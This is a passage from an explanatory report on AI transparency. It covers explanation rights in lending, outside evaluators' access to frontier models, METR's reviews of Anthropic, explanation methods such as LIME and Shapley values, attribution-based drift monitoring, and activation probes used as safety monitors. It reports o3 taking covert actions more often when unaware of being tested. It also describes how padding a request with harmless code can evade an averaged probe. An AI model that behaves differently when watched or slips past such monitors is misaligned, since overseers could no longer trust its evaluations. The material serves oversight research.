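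The limitation to fully automated decisions leaves a gap, because a lender could argue that its loan officers make the final choice. The court had already narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The AI Act's right to an explanation will also cover decisions that people make based on a system's output.

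American lenders have a more specific duty, which predates modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or say that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach its required score. Official guidance suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

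The duty to give applicants a reason for a decision applies whether a person or a neural network made it. Applicants can use the stated reason to challenge errors, such as a missed payment that never happened. But they cannot check whether the reason matches what the network did, because that requires access to the system.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Outside evaluators have usually had black-box access to a company's models. Apollo Research argues that this is no longer enough to determine whether an advanced model might deceive people or escape their control, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

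Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI to measure how often the model o3 took covert actions. Deleting passages of reasoning in which the model noted that it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Awareness of being tested therefore affected the measured rate, although the test still detected covert actions when the reasoning was left unaltered.

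Evaluators who can read only a model's written reasoning may also miss most of its test awareness. When Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in its model Mythos Preview, it found a rate of 6.5 per cent in the activations, against 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning.

Apollo's blog post, written with the research institute AVERI, therefore asks for several forms of access:

- the model's complete chain of thought, along with permission to train the model further;
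- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has hidden;
- the activations;
- a version in which the company has suppressed the model's awareness of tests, if the company uses one internally.

As a general principle, outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators needed, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

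Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule. The o3 experiment is still good evidence for at least part of the proposal, because nobody could have run it with black-box access. The researchers needed to edit the model's reasoning, which a company can allow on its own computers, so some useful tests don't require the weights. The case for access to activations is less certain because it depends on how well anyone can interpret them.

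### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how staff used its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from those models automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

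METR then reviewed two sections of the August report under different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together but could not examine the evidence behind it.

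METR had the private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In private, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible, though the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement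 was consistent with all of this, but it gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

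Auditors' access also depends on companies' goodwill. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also says that METR needed to stay on good terms with all four, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

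In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to employees'. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) had already argued that the plan was no substitute for oversight. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

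METR contradicted Anthropic on the warning threshold, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas METR can only publish, subject to redactions. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary, so they don't give auditors the powers of a bank supervisor.

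### Security and confidentiality

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious people could misuse it and because some of it, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's October study removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a commercial argument, though a company worried about the pace of AI could also make it on safety grounds.

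Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses. If a developer gave its weights to ten such organisations, there would be ten more places to defend.

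To reduce the danger, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Apollo suggests that evaluators could do sensitive work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

These measures address the security objection better than the commercial one. An evaluator can study a model on the developer's premises without taking anything away, so the risk of theft justifies controlling access but not refusing it. But competitors can read any finding the evaluator publishes. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, which involved a similar conflict, the Court of Justice left the decision about disclosure to an authority or a court, whereas in METR's study of Anthropic, the company decided what to remove.

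### Does disclosure make anyone accountable?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without Knowing* that seeing a system is different from understanding it, and that people who understand it may still have no power to change anything. Their argument challenges an assumption behind much of the case for transparency, that people who can see what an organisation does can hold it to account. If the imaginary lender published its network's weights and every test result, most applicants would not understand them, and one who did might still have no other lender to go to.

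Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. Organisations can hide important facts in large volumes of documents. Disclosure can expose vulnerable people to harm, and can shift the work of oversight onto individuals who have no time for it. Disclosed information also goes out of date as systems change. Their main objection is that an algorithm's effects come from how it works with people and institutions, so even a perfect view of the code would miss much of what matters. Ananny and Crawford suggest asking whether anyone should build a system if experts with complete access to it still can't describe how it succeeds and fails.

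Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Because the law left employers so much discretion over whether their tools were covered, neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell from a missing report whether an employer was breaking the law.

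Disclosure sometimes leads to change. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested products from the companies named in Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of commercial computer vision products. All three companies had reduced their error rates for women with darker skin, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. Other differences between the companies may explain part of this, but the pattern fits the view that public criticism made the named companies act.

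Gender Shades had advantages that most disclosures lack. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced a complicated subject to a few error rates that anyone could compare, and the companies had competitors and reputations to worry about and were able to fix the fault. A 200-page system card offers no such simple comparison, and a customer who dislikes what it contains may find that rival models are no better documented.

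Disclosure can also change what a company knows about itself. Anthropic's staff found their fourth incident because they were preparing transcripts for METR. Ananny and Crawford's objection has less force here, since the benefit came from having to collect the evidence for a reader who might ask questions and didn't depend on the public understanding it.

Their argument is best read as a demand for more than disclosure. The GDPR comes closer to meeting that demand than a model card does, because a person who receives a poor explanation can complain to an authority that can inspect the system and impose a fine. The authority still has to judge whether the explanation is true, and for a neural network that judgment depends on the method that produced the explanation.

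## How are the decisions of scoring and classification models explained?

An authority that wants to check a lender's reasons has to know how the lender arrived at them. If people can read the model, the lender can take the reasons directly from its rules. Otherwise the lender needs a separate method to explain the decision afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Hospitals and courts face the same choice, whether their models estimate a number, such as a risk, or sort cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse".

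### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin traces scorecards in criminal justice back to at least 1928. A hand-designed model from that year counted being a "recent immigrant" towards a person's risk of violating parole, a flaw that anyone reading the scorecard could see immediately.

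Programs can now learn scorecards from data. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person released from prison will be arrested within three years, using only age and earlier arrests. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for being under 25 and one for the arrests. That total of 2 means a 73.1 per cent risk. A 30-year-old with the same record scores 1, which means a 50 per cent risk.

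A rule list is even shorter. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin gives this one, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
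4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest total of the share of past cases it gets wrong and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the list includes a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the program found the best possible list in under a minute.

Additive models can follow more complicated patterns. They add up a separate contribution from each feature (an input such as income or age), and people can plot each contribution as a curve. The imaginary lender's model might add nothing to the estimated risk for debts up to £20,000, one percentage point for every further £1,000 up to £30,000, and a constant 10 points above that. A loan officer could see from the plot that the model treats debts of £30,000 and £60,000 alike, and ask whether it should.

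The pneumonia case that Lipton cited shows why such curves are useful. In the 1990s, neural networks were the most accurate models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. But a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and nobody could tell what the networks had learned, so the researchers judged the networks too dangerous to use on patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the records of about 14,000 patients and used an additive model that also included interactions between some pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried.

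The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, and it also assigned a lower risk to patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain, who had probably also received faster care. This time doctors could see the pattern and remove it by setting asthma's contribution to zero. That repair depends on somebody recognising that a curve is wrong. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous for a patient with pneumonia, but a lender may not know what the right curve for a new kind of data looks like.

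### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them.

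An explanation that predicts every output of a model correctly may still cite features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's explanation would be false, even though the scores could still affect defendants of different races unequally.

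COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistyped 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of the forms would contain at least one mistake. The three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, which gives courts a reason to question paying for COMPAS. But the comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, since experts designed COMPAS and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

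Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features such as income and age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on the same data. Being able to read the results helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to faults in the data.

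*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) reports that IBM researchers entered a credit-scoring competition with a model that had just two rules of three conditions each. It predicted repayment correctly for 72 per cent of applicants, against about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. Over 100,000 applications, that difference would mean about 2,000 more wrong predictions.

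Opaque models have outperformed simpler ones by clearer margins in other comparisons. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compared models on three medical datasets and found that gradient boosted trees beat linear models on all of them. Gradient boosted trees combine hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The paper also simulated a risk that depended only on age and body mass. As that relationship became more curved, the linear model began to give weight to features that had no effect. People can therefore draw false conclusions about the world from a model that is easy to read. This is a weakness of linear models more than of additive models, which can fit curves.

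The dispute could be settled case by case. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing an opaque model be required to report how accurate a readable one would be, so that a regulator could judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opacity. A stricter version would ban the opaque model if a readable one did equally well. In *Transparent AI*, a 2025 guide from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues advise developers to prefer readable models whenever performance allows.

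Image models are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. They are often explained with heat maps that highlight the important areas, but Rudin shows that the heat maps of one dog photograph look much the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built networks that calculate a weight for every pixel and add up the weighted pixels. The resulting heat map is part of this calculation and therefore consistent with it.

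But one version classified simple shapes accurately while its weights located them barely better than chance. It recognised the shape first, then encoded the answer in meaningless weights. Other versions did produce maps that matched the shapes, but even they only moved the part that nobody can interpret from the features to the calculation of the weights.

### LIME's local approximation

Many organisations already have an opaque model and want to explain it. One financial institution that worked with Arya and colleagues had four questions about each of its models: which features matter most overall, which features drove a particular decision, what small change would alter that decision, and whether similar cases get the same result. The best-known post-hoc methods address the second question with attributions, which are numbers that show how much each feature contributed to the output.

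Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one such method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs only black-box access, and works like this:

1. Start with the case to be explained and create many altered copies of it, for example with a slightly higher income or lower debts.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
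3. Give the copies most like the original the most influence.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs, and report its weights as the explanation.

Even a complicated curve looks straight from close up, but the user chooses how close, and that choice can change the explanation of the same decision. For example, an applicant with debts of £25,000 is on the steep part of the lender's debt curve. If the copies have debts between £24,000 and £26,000, LIME estimates that each extra £1,000 adds one percentage point to the risk. If they are spread evenly from £5,000 to £45,000 and all count equally, the best straight line rises by less than 0.4 points per £1,000, because most of that range is on the flat parts of the curve.

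LIME also creates its copies at random, so a second run can give different weights. In *FMMO*, a study of how to monitor models in use, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) left LIME out of their experiments because they couldn't have distinguished a real change in the explanations from LIME's own variation.

### Shapley values

The other common way to compute attributions is a formula from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members when some of them contribute more together than separately. To explain a model's output for one person, the formula treats the features as the team and the difference between that output and the model's average output as the winnings.

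Suppose a model predicts the probability that an application will be approved from just two features, income and postcode. With neither known, the prediction is the average, 0.50. With only the applicant's income known it is 0.40, with only the postcode 0.45, and with both 0.20. The effect of each feature depends on which becomes known first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
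|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

Income receives −0.175 and postcode −0.125. They add up to −0.30, which is exactly the change from 0.50 to 0.20. For a model with *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ [ |*T*|! (*p* − |*T*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*T* with *j*) − *v*(*T*) ].

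Here *T* is a set of features that leaves out *j*, |*T*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*T*) is the prediction when only those features are known. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *T* come before *j*, and the second is the change in the prediction when *j* is added to *T*. With two features, both shares are one half, as in the table.

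The result doesn't show how the features work together. Alone, income lowers the prediction by 0.10 and postcode lowers it by 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.30. The method splits the extra 0.15 equally between them. An applicant who saw only the two totals wouldn't learn that half of the reduction came from the combination. Lundberg and colleagues offer an extended version that reports such joint effects separately.

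The formula also doesn't specify how to treat an unknown feature, and most models can't run with a missing value. One can average the model's output over past applicants who share the known features, or fill the gap with values drawn from all applicants, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Suppose the lender's model ignores postcodes, but people in some postcodes earn less. The first method still gives postcode an attribution, because knowing the postcode changes the expected prediction, while the second gives it zero. A lender that says "postcode played no part" should say which method it used.

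Calculating the values exactly is slow for most models because the number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature, and twenty features already form more than a million. SHAP, a popular family of programs, usually estimates the values from a sample. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method, now known as TreeSHAP. They estimated that a general method would have needed almost two days of computing for their kidney-disease data, and its estimates would still have varied from run to run. TreeSHAP is reliable in that it gives the same answer every time, but whether the answer is valid depends on how the reader interprets it.

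### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant usually cares more about what would have led to approval than about attributions. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the EU Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A program starts from the refused application and searches for the nearest one that the model would approve. Someone must define "nearest", for example by deciding whether £1,000 less debt is a bigger change than £1,000 more income.

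Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 20 per cent, and two applicants both have a risk of 22 per cent. One has debts of £28,000 and could lower the risk to 19 per cent by repaying £3,000. The other has debts of £40,000, on the flat part of the curve, and would have to repay £13,000 to get the same result.

An applicant or auditor can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application, a more direct test than any attribution allows. But the search usually finds several counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to report. Some are useless because they call for changes the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older. Others go out of date when the lender changes its model. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that counterfactuals don't help people weigh facts the model never received, such as a job offer that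 starts next month.

Methods in this family can be more convincing than LIME. Arya and colleagues describe a company that used a language-processing model to sort customer complaints. A contrastive method identified which words were enough to keep a complaint in its category and which would have moved it to another. The company's experts found about 80 per cent of this method's explanations for the model's mistakes reasonable, against 40 per cent for an earlier method that resembled LIME. These ratings reflect the experts' impressions and don't show that the explanations were faithful.

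### Tracking attributions over time

People who monitor models need other signals because the correct answers are often not known until later. For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners, all of whom included both performance and changes in the data among the things to monitor. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells monitoring software.

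Attributions offer another signal that doesn't depend on outcomes. The lender calculates them for every decision, stores them in its log, and compares each month's values with those from the training data. If postcode used to matter little and now often determines the decision, the lender should find out why, even if the approval rate hasn't changed.

Amazon sells a tool that automates a simple version of this. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the tool compares how features rank by attribution in live data and in training, and raises an alert when the NDCG score falls below 0.90. Suppose the average attributions in training were 0.5 for debts, 0.3 for income and 0.2 for postcode, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. The tool divides the first attribution by 1, the second by about 1.58 and the third by 2, then adds the results to get 0.79.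 If the order in live data is postcode, debts, income, the same calculation with the training attributions in that order gives 0.67. The score is 0.67 divided by 0.79, or about 0.84, so the lender gets an alert. If postcode's influence had grown without overtaking income, the score would have stayed at 1.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare whole distributions of attributions instead of rankings. They train a second model to predict whether a set of attributions comes from the old data or the new. If the second model does no better than chance, the original model is treating new cases like old ones. Otherwise, the second model's weights show which features account for the difference.

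In simulations, tracking attributions had advantages over tracking inputs or outputs alone. When two features became correlated but each kept the same distribution, the attributions shifted clearly, while tests of one feature at a time detected no change. A test of all the inputs together could also detect the new correlation, so the advantage in this case is only over simpler tests. When a feature that the model didn't use changed, tests of the inputs flagged the change, but the attributions correctly stayed the same. When changes in two features cancelled out, the attributions changed even though the predictions looked the same as before.

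The same approach can help find proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic such as age or race. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) trains a second model to predict people's protected group from their attributions alone. Suppose the lender's model raises young applicants' scores by 0.10 for their income and lowers them by 0.10 for their postcode, while for older applicants it does the reverse. Both groups have the same average score and could have the same approval rate, but their attributions differ, so the second model can identify the young applicants.

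A result like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. If young applicants earn less, their income attributions will differ from those of older applicants even in a model that most people would consider fair. Someone then has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason or a substitute for age. The lender also has to know its applicants' ages to run the test.

### Do attributions warn earlier than inputs or accuracy?

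Early studies were encouraging. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, training it on one year of records and running it on the next three. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the input features, one room's contribution jumped at the moment of the swap. The same method also found a real fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed. Because it explains errors, however, it can only be used once the true outcomes are known, which takes hours for a hospital procedure but can take years for a loan.

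Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, avoided that delay by explaining predictions. Their model, trained on data from before COVID-19, estimated which patients at a Southampton emergency department would need to be admitted. They followed it until the end of April 2020. During the pandemic, its accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.826 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first weeks of March, the drop was not yet statistically detectable, but breathing rate and how patients arrived had already become more important to the model's predictions.

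The change in feature importance came before the change in accuracy, but the study didn't test whether it would have raised an alarm earlier than the inputs themselves. The department could also see that fewer people were walking in and that a larger share needed admission. Breathing rate had already become more important to the model in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, but accuracy stayed stable, so a warning that the model was failing would have been a false alarm.

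Two studies from 2026 tested the limits more directly. Zafar and colleagues added artificial noise to several datasets and found that TreeSHAP's ranking of the most important features often did not change. In the COMPAS data, adding strong noise to age and race raised the false positive rate from 38 to 70 per cent for the protected group, and from 10 to 36 per cent for the privileged group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's five most important features before or after the noise was added, so an auditor who checked only that list would have missed the harm.

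The study is a good argument against relying on a short list of features, but a weaker one against attributions in general, because the full distributions may have changed even though the top features stayed in the same order. The researchers propose combining several detectors and calling for an audit if any of them reacts. At least one reacted in every experiment they listed, including one where the model's accuracy score fell from 87.00 to 86.99. They acknowledge that this approach risks too many false alarms and that more tests on harmless changes are needed.

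Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, changed the data step by step and recorded whether the attributions triggered an alarm before each model's statistical guarantee failed. The models classify graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them, such as payments between accounts. Each model gives a set of possible answers, and the guarantee is that this set will contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time.

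In the simulated graphs, a model could recognise a positive case by either of two patterns. If one pattern faded slowly, the attributions moved to the other while the answers were still correct. The researchers ran each kind of change 30 times:

| Change to the simulated graphs | Typical result for the main attribution signal |
|---|---|
| One pattern's nodes gradually disappear | alarm 13 steps early |
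| One pattern's links gradually thin out | alarm 9 steps early |
| One pattern's links gradually move to new nodes | alarm 14 steps late |
| Both patterns collapse at once | alarm 1 step late |
| Links become denser everywhere | no alarm, though the guarantee failed every time |
| Harmless traffic increases | no alarm |

The early warnings depended on the model having learned both patterns. Only 18 of the 30 models performed well enough without the pattern that faded first. For those 18, the alarm came 29 steps early when nodes disappeared. The other 12 typically gave no advance warning of gradual changes.

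Tracking the inputs worked at least as well as tracking the attributions. With every detector set to ignore the harmless change, a simple measure of each node's number of links gave a typical lead of 8 steps across the harmful changes, against 3 for the attributions. It also caught the increase in density that the attributions missed. On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift added, the input measure led by 32 steps and the attributions by 27, but the input measure gave two false alarms in 15 stable runs and the attributions gave none. When a real darknet market shut down suddenly, none of the signals that work without the right answers gave any warning.

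There is therefore better evidence that attributions are a specific signal of drift than that they are an early one. They don't respond to some changes that don't affect the model, and they show which features are involved. *DriftGuard* (2026), which applies them to supply-chain forecasts, also reports that they identify the causes of drift better than errors alone.

No version of this signal can detect a change in the link between the features and the outcome, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. If interest rates doubled, borrowers with the same incomes and debts would default more often, but the lender's model would give them the same estimates and attributions as before. The lender would learn that the estimates had become too low only when borrowers missed payments.

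### When attributions mislead

The best-known objections to attributions date from 2020 to 2024, but they matter because organisations still use LIME and Shapley values. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied several methods to the same predictions. The methods often gave conflicting answers about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had met such conflicts at work and had no principled way to resolve them.

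Sometimes the methods disagree because they measure different things. For the applicant with debts of £40,000, the lender's curve is flat, so slightly higher or lower debts would leave the risk unchanged. LIME, with closely similar copies, therefore shows that debts have no effect. The Shapley value instead compares what debts add to this applicant's risk with what they add to the average applicant's. If they add 10 points and 3 points respectively, the Shapley value is +7. Both results are correct, and which one the lender should use depends on what it wants to know.

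Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that when features are correlated, several explanations can fit a model's behaviour around a case equally well, though at most one of them matches how the model works. If income and postcode nearly always change together, it may be impossible to tell from the data which of them the model uses. Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove an explanation right, since the methods can share a fault. Some heat maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights.

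A dishonest developer could also exploit these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate in its real decisions while LIME and SHAP attribute those decisions to innocuous features. This is possible because both methods test a model partly on artificial cases, which can differ enough from real ones for the model to treat them differently. Attributions supplied by a company under investigation are therefore poor evidence that its model doesn't discriminate. An auditor can compare the decisions that real applicants received, since any discrimination that affects people must show up there. White-box access would also make the deception harder to maintain.

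Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues raised a deeper problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers methods that, like Shapley values, produce attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline such as the average, and for which the attributions for a sum of two models are the sum of the attributions for each. If the models can be complicated enough, using such attributions to infer how the output would respond to a small change in the input may be no better than guessing, because in the worst case the true positive rate is no higher than the false positive rate.

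The debt curve shows why. The applicant with debts of £40,000 has a Shapley value of +7 because debts add 10 points to their risk, against an average of 3. The value would still be +7 if the curve rose or fell gently at £40,000 instead of staying flat, as long as its height there and its average were the same. The Shapley value depends on the curve's height relative to its average, but an applicant deciding whether to repay £1,000 needs to know its slope.

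The theorem doesn't apply to simple models such as weighted sums, where the slope is the same everywhere. It also matters less for monitoring than for individual advice, because a detector can find a change by comparing this month's attributions with last month's, without anyone inferring a slope from them.

For advice to applicants, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question and running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. The lender could use the +7 to support its statement that high debts raised the applicant's estimated risk. But to tell the applicant how much to repay, it would have to run the model again with lower debts.

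## Can a classifier on internal activations watch a language model in use?

The lender's scoring model receives a few named facts, so people can ask how much each one counted, but a chatbot receives whatever its users type. The company that runs it may want to know when somebody asks for help with a cyberattack, but staff can't read millions of conversations. A second language model could read them all, but if it were as capable as the first, it might double the cost of the service. A probe costs much less because it is a small classifier that uses activations the chatbot's model already calculates. It detects a property of a text, such as a request for an attack. Running a probe requires white-box access, so only the company or someone with a copy of the model's weights can do it.

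### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer it calculates a list of activations for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the list has 4,096 numbers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information the layers of a network contain, and companies later turned them into monitors. Building one takes four steps:

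1. Collect example texts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the language model on the examples and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. The language model's own weights stay the same.
4. Use a separate set of examples to choose a threshold, which is the score above which the probe flags a text.

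A probe detects only the property that people labelled, unlike methods such as sparse autoencoders, which search activations for patterns without labels.

The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average. For a text *S* with *n* tokens, its score is

*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*(*j*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens, *x*(*j*) is the list of activations for token *j*, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only two activations per token and the weights were 2 and −1. A token with activations 3 and 1 would score 5, a token with activations 1 and 2 would score 0, and a text made of these two tokens would score 2.5. If the threshold were 1, the probe would flag it.

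Running a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while running the model itself takes about eight billion, or two million times as many. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

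### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

The most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes built to detect requests for cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The harmless test prompts included questions about how past break-ins worked and requests to check code for weaknesses.

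The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,000 short examples. But Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, enough for the code of several large programs. They tested the probes on such inputs by placing harmful requests before, after or between large bodies of ordinary code. The averaged linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones.

Averaging caused the failure. Suppose a harmful request consists of 20 tokens that score 5 each, and harmless tokens score −1. The request alone averages 5, but the average drops to 0.2 with 80 harmless tokens around it and to −0.88 with 980. An attacker could get past the probe by pasting in a lot of harmless code.

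Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average solves this, because the maximum stays at 5 no matter how much code surrounds the request. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the probe. For an input of 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59 per cent.

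The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average as its score. A single odd token affects this score less than it would a plain maximum, while a harmful sentence still stands out in a long document.

| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
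|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
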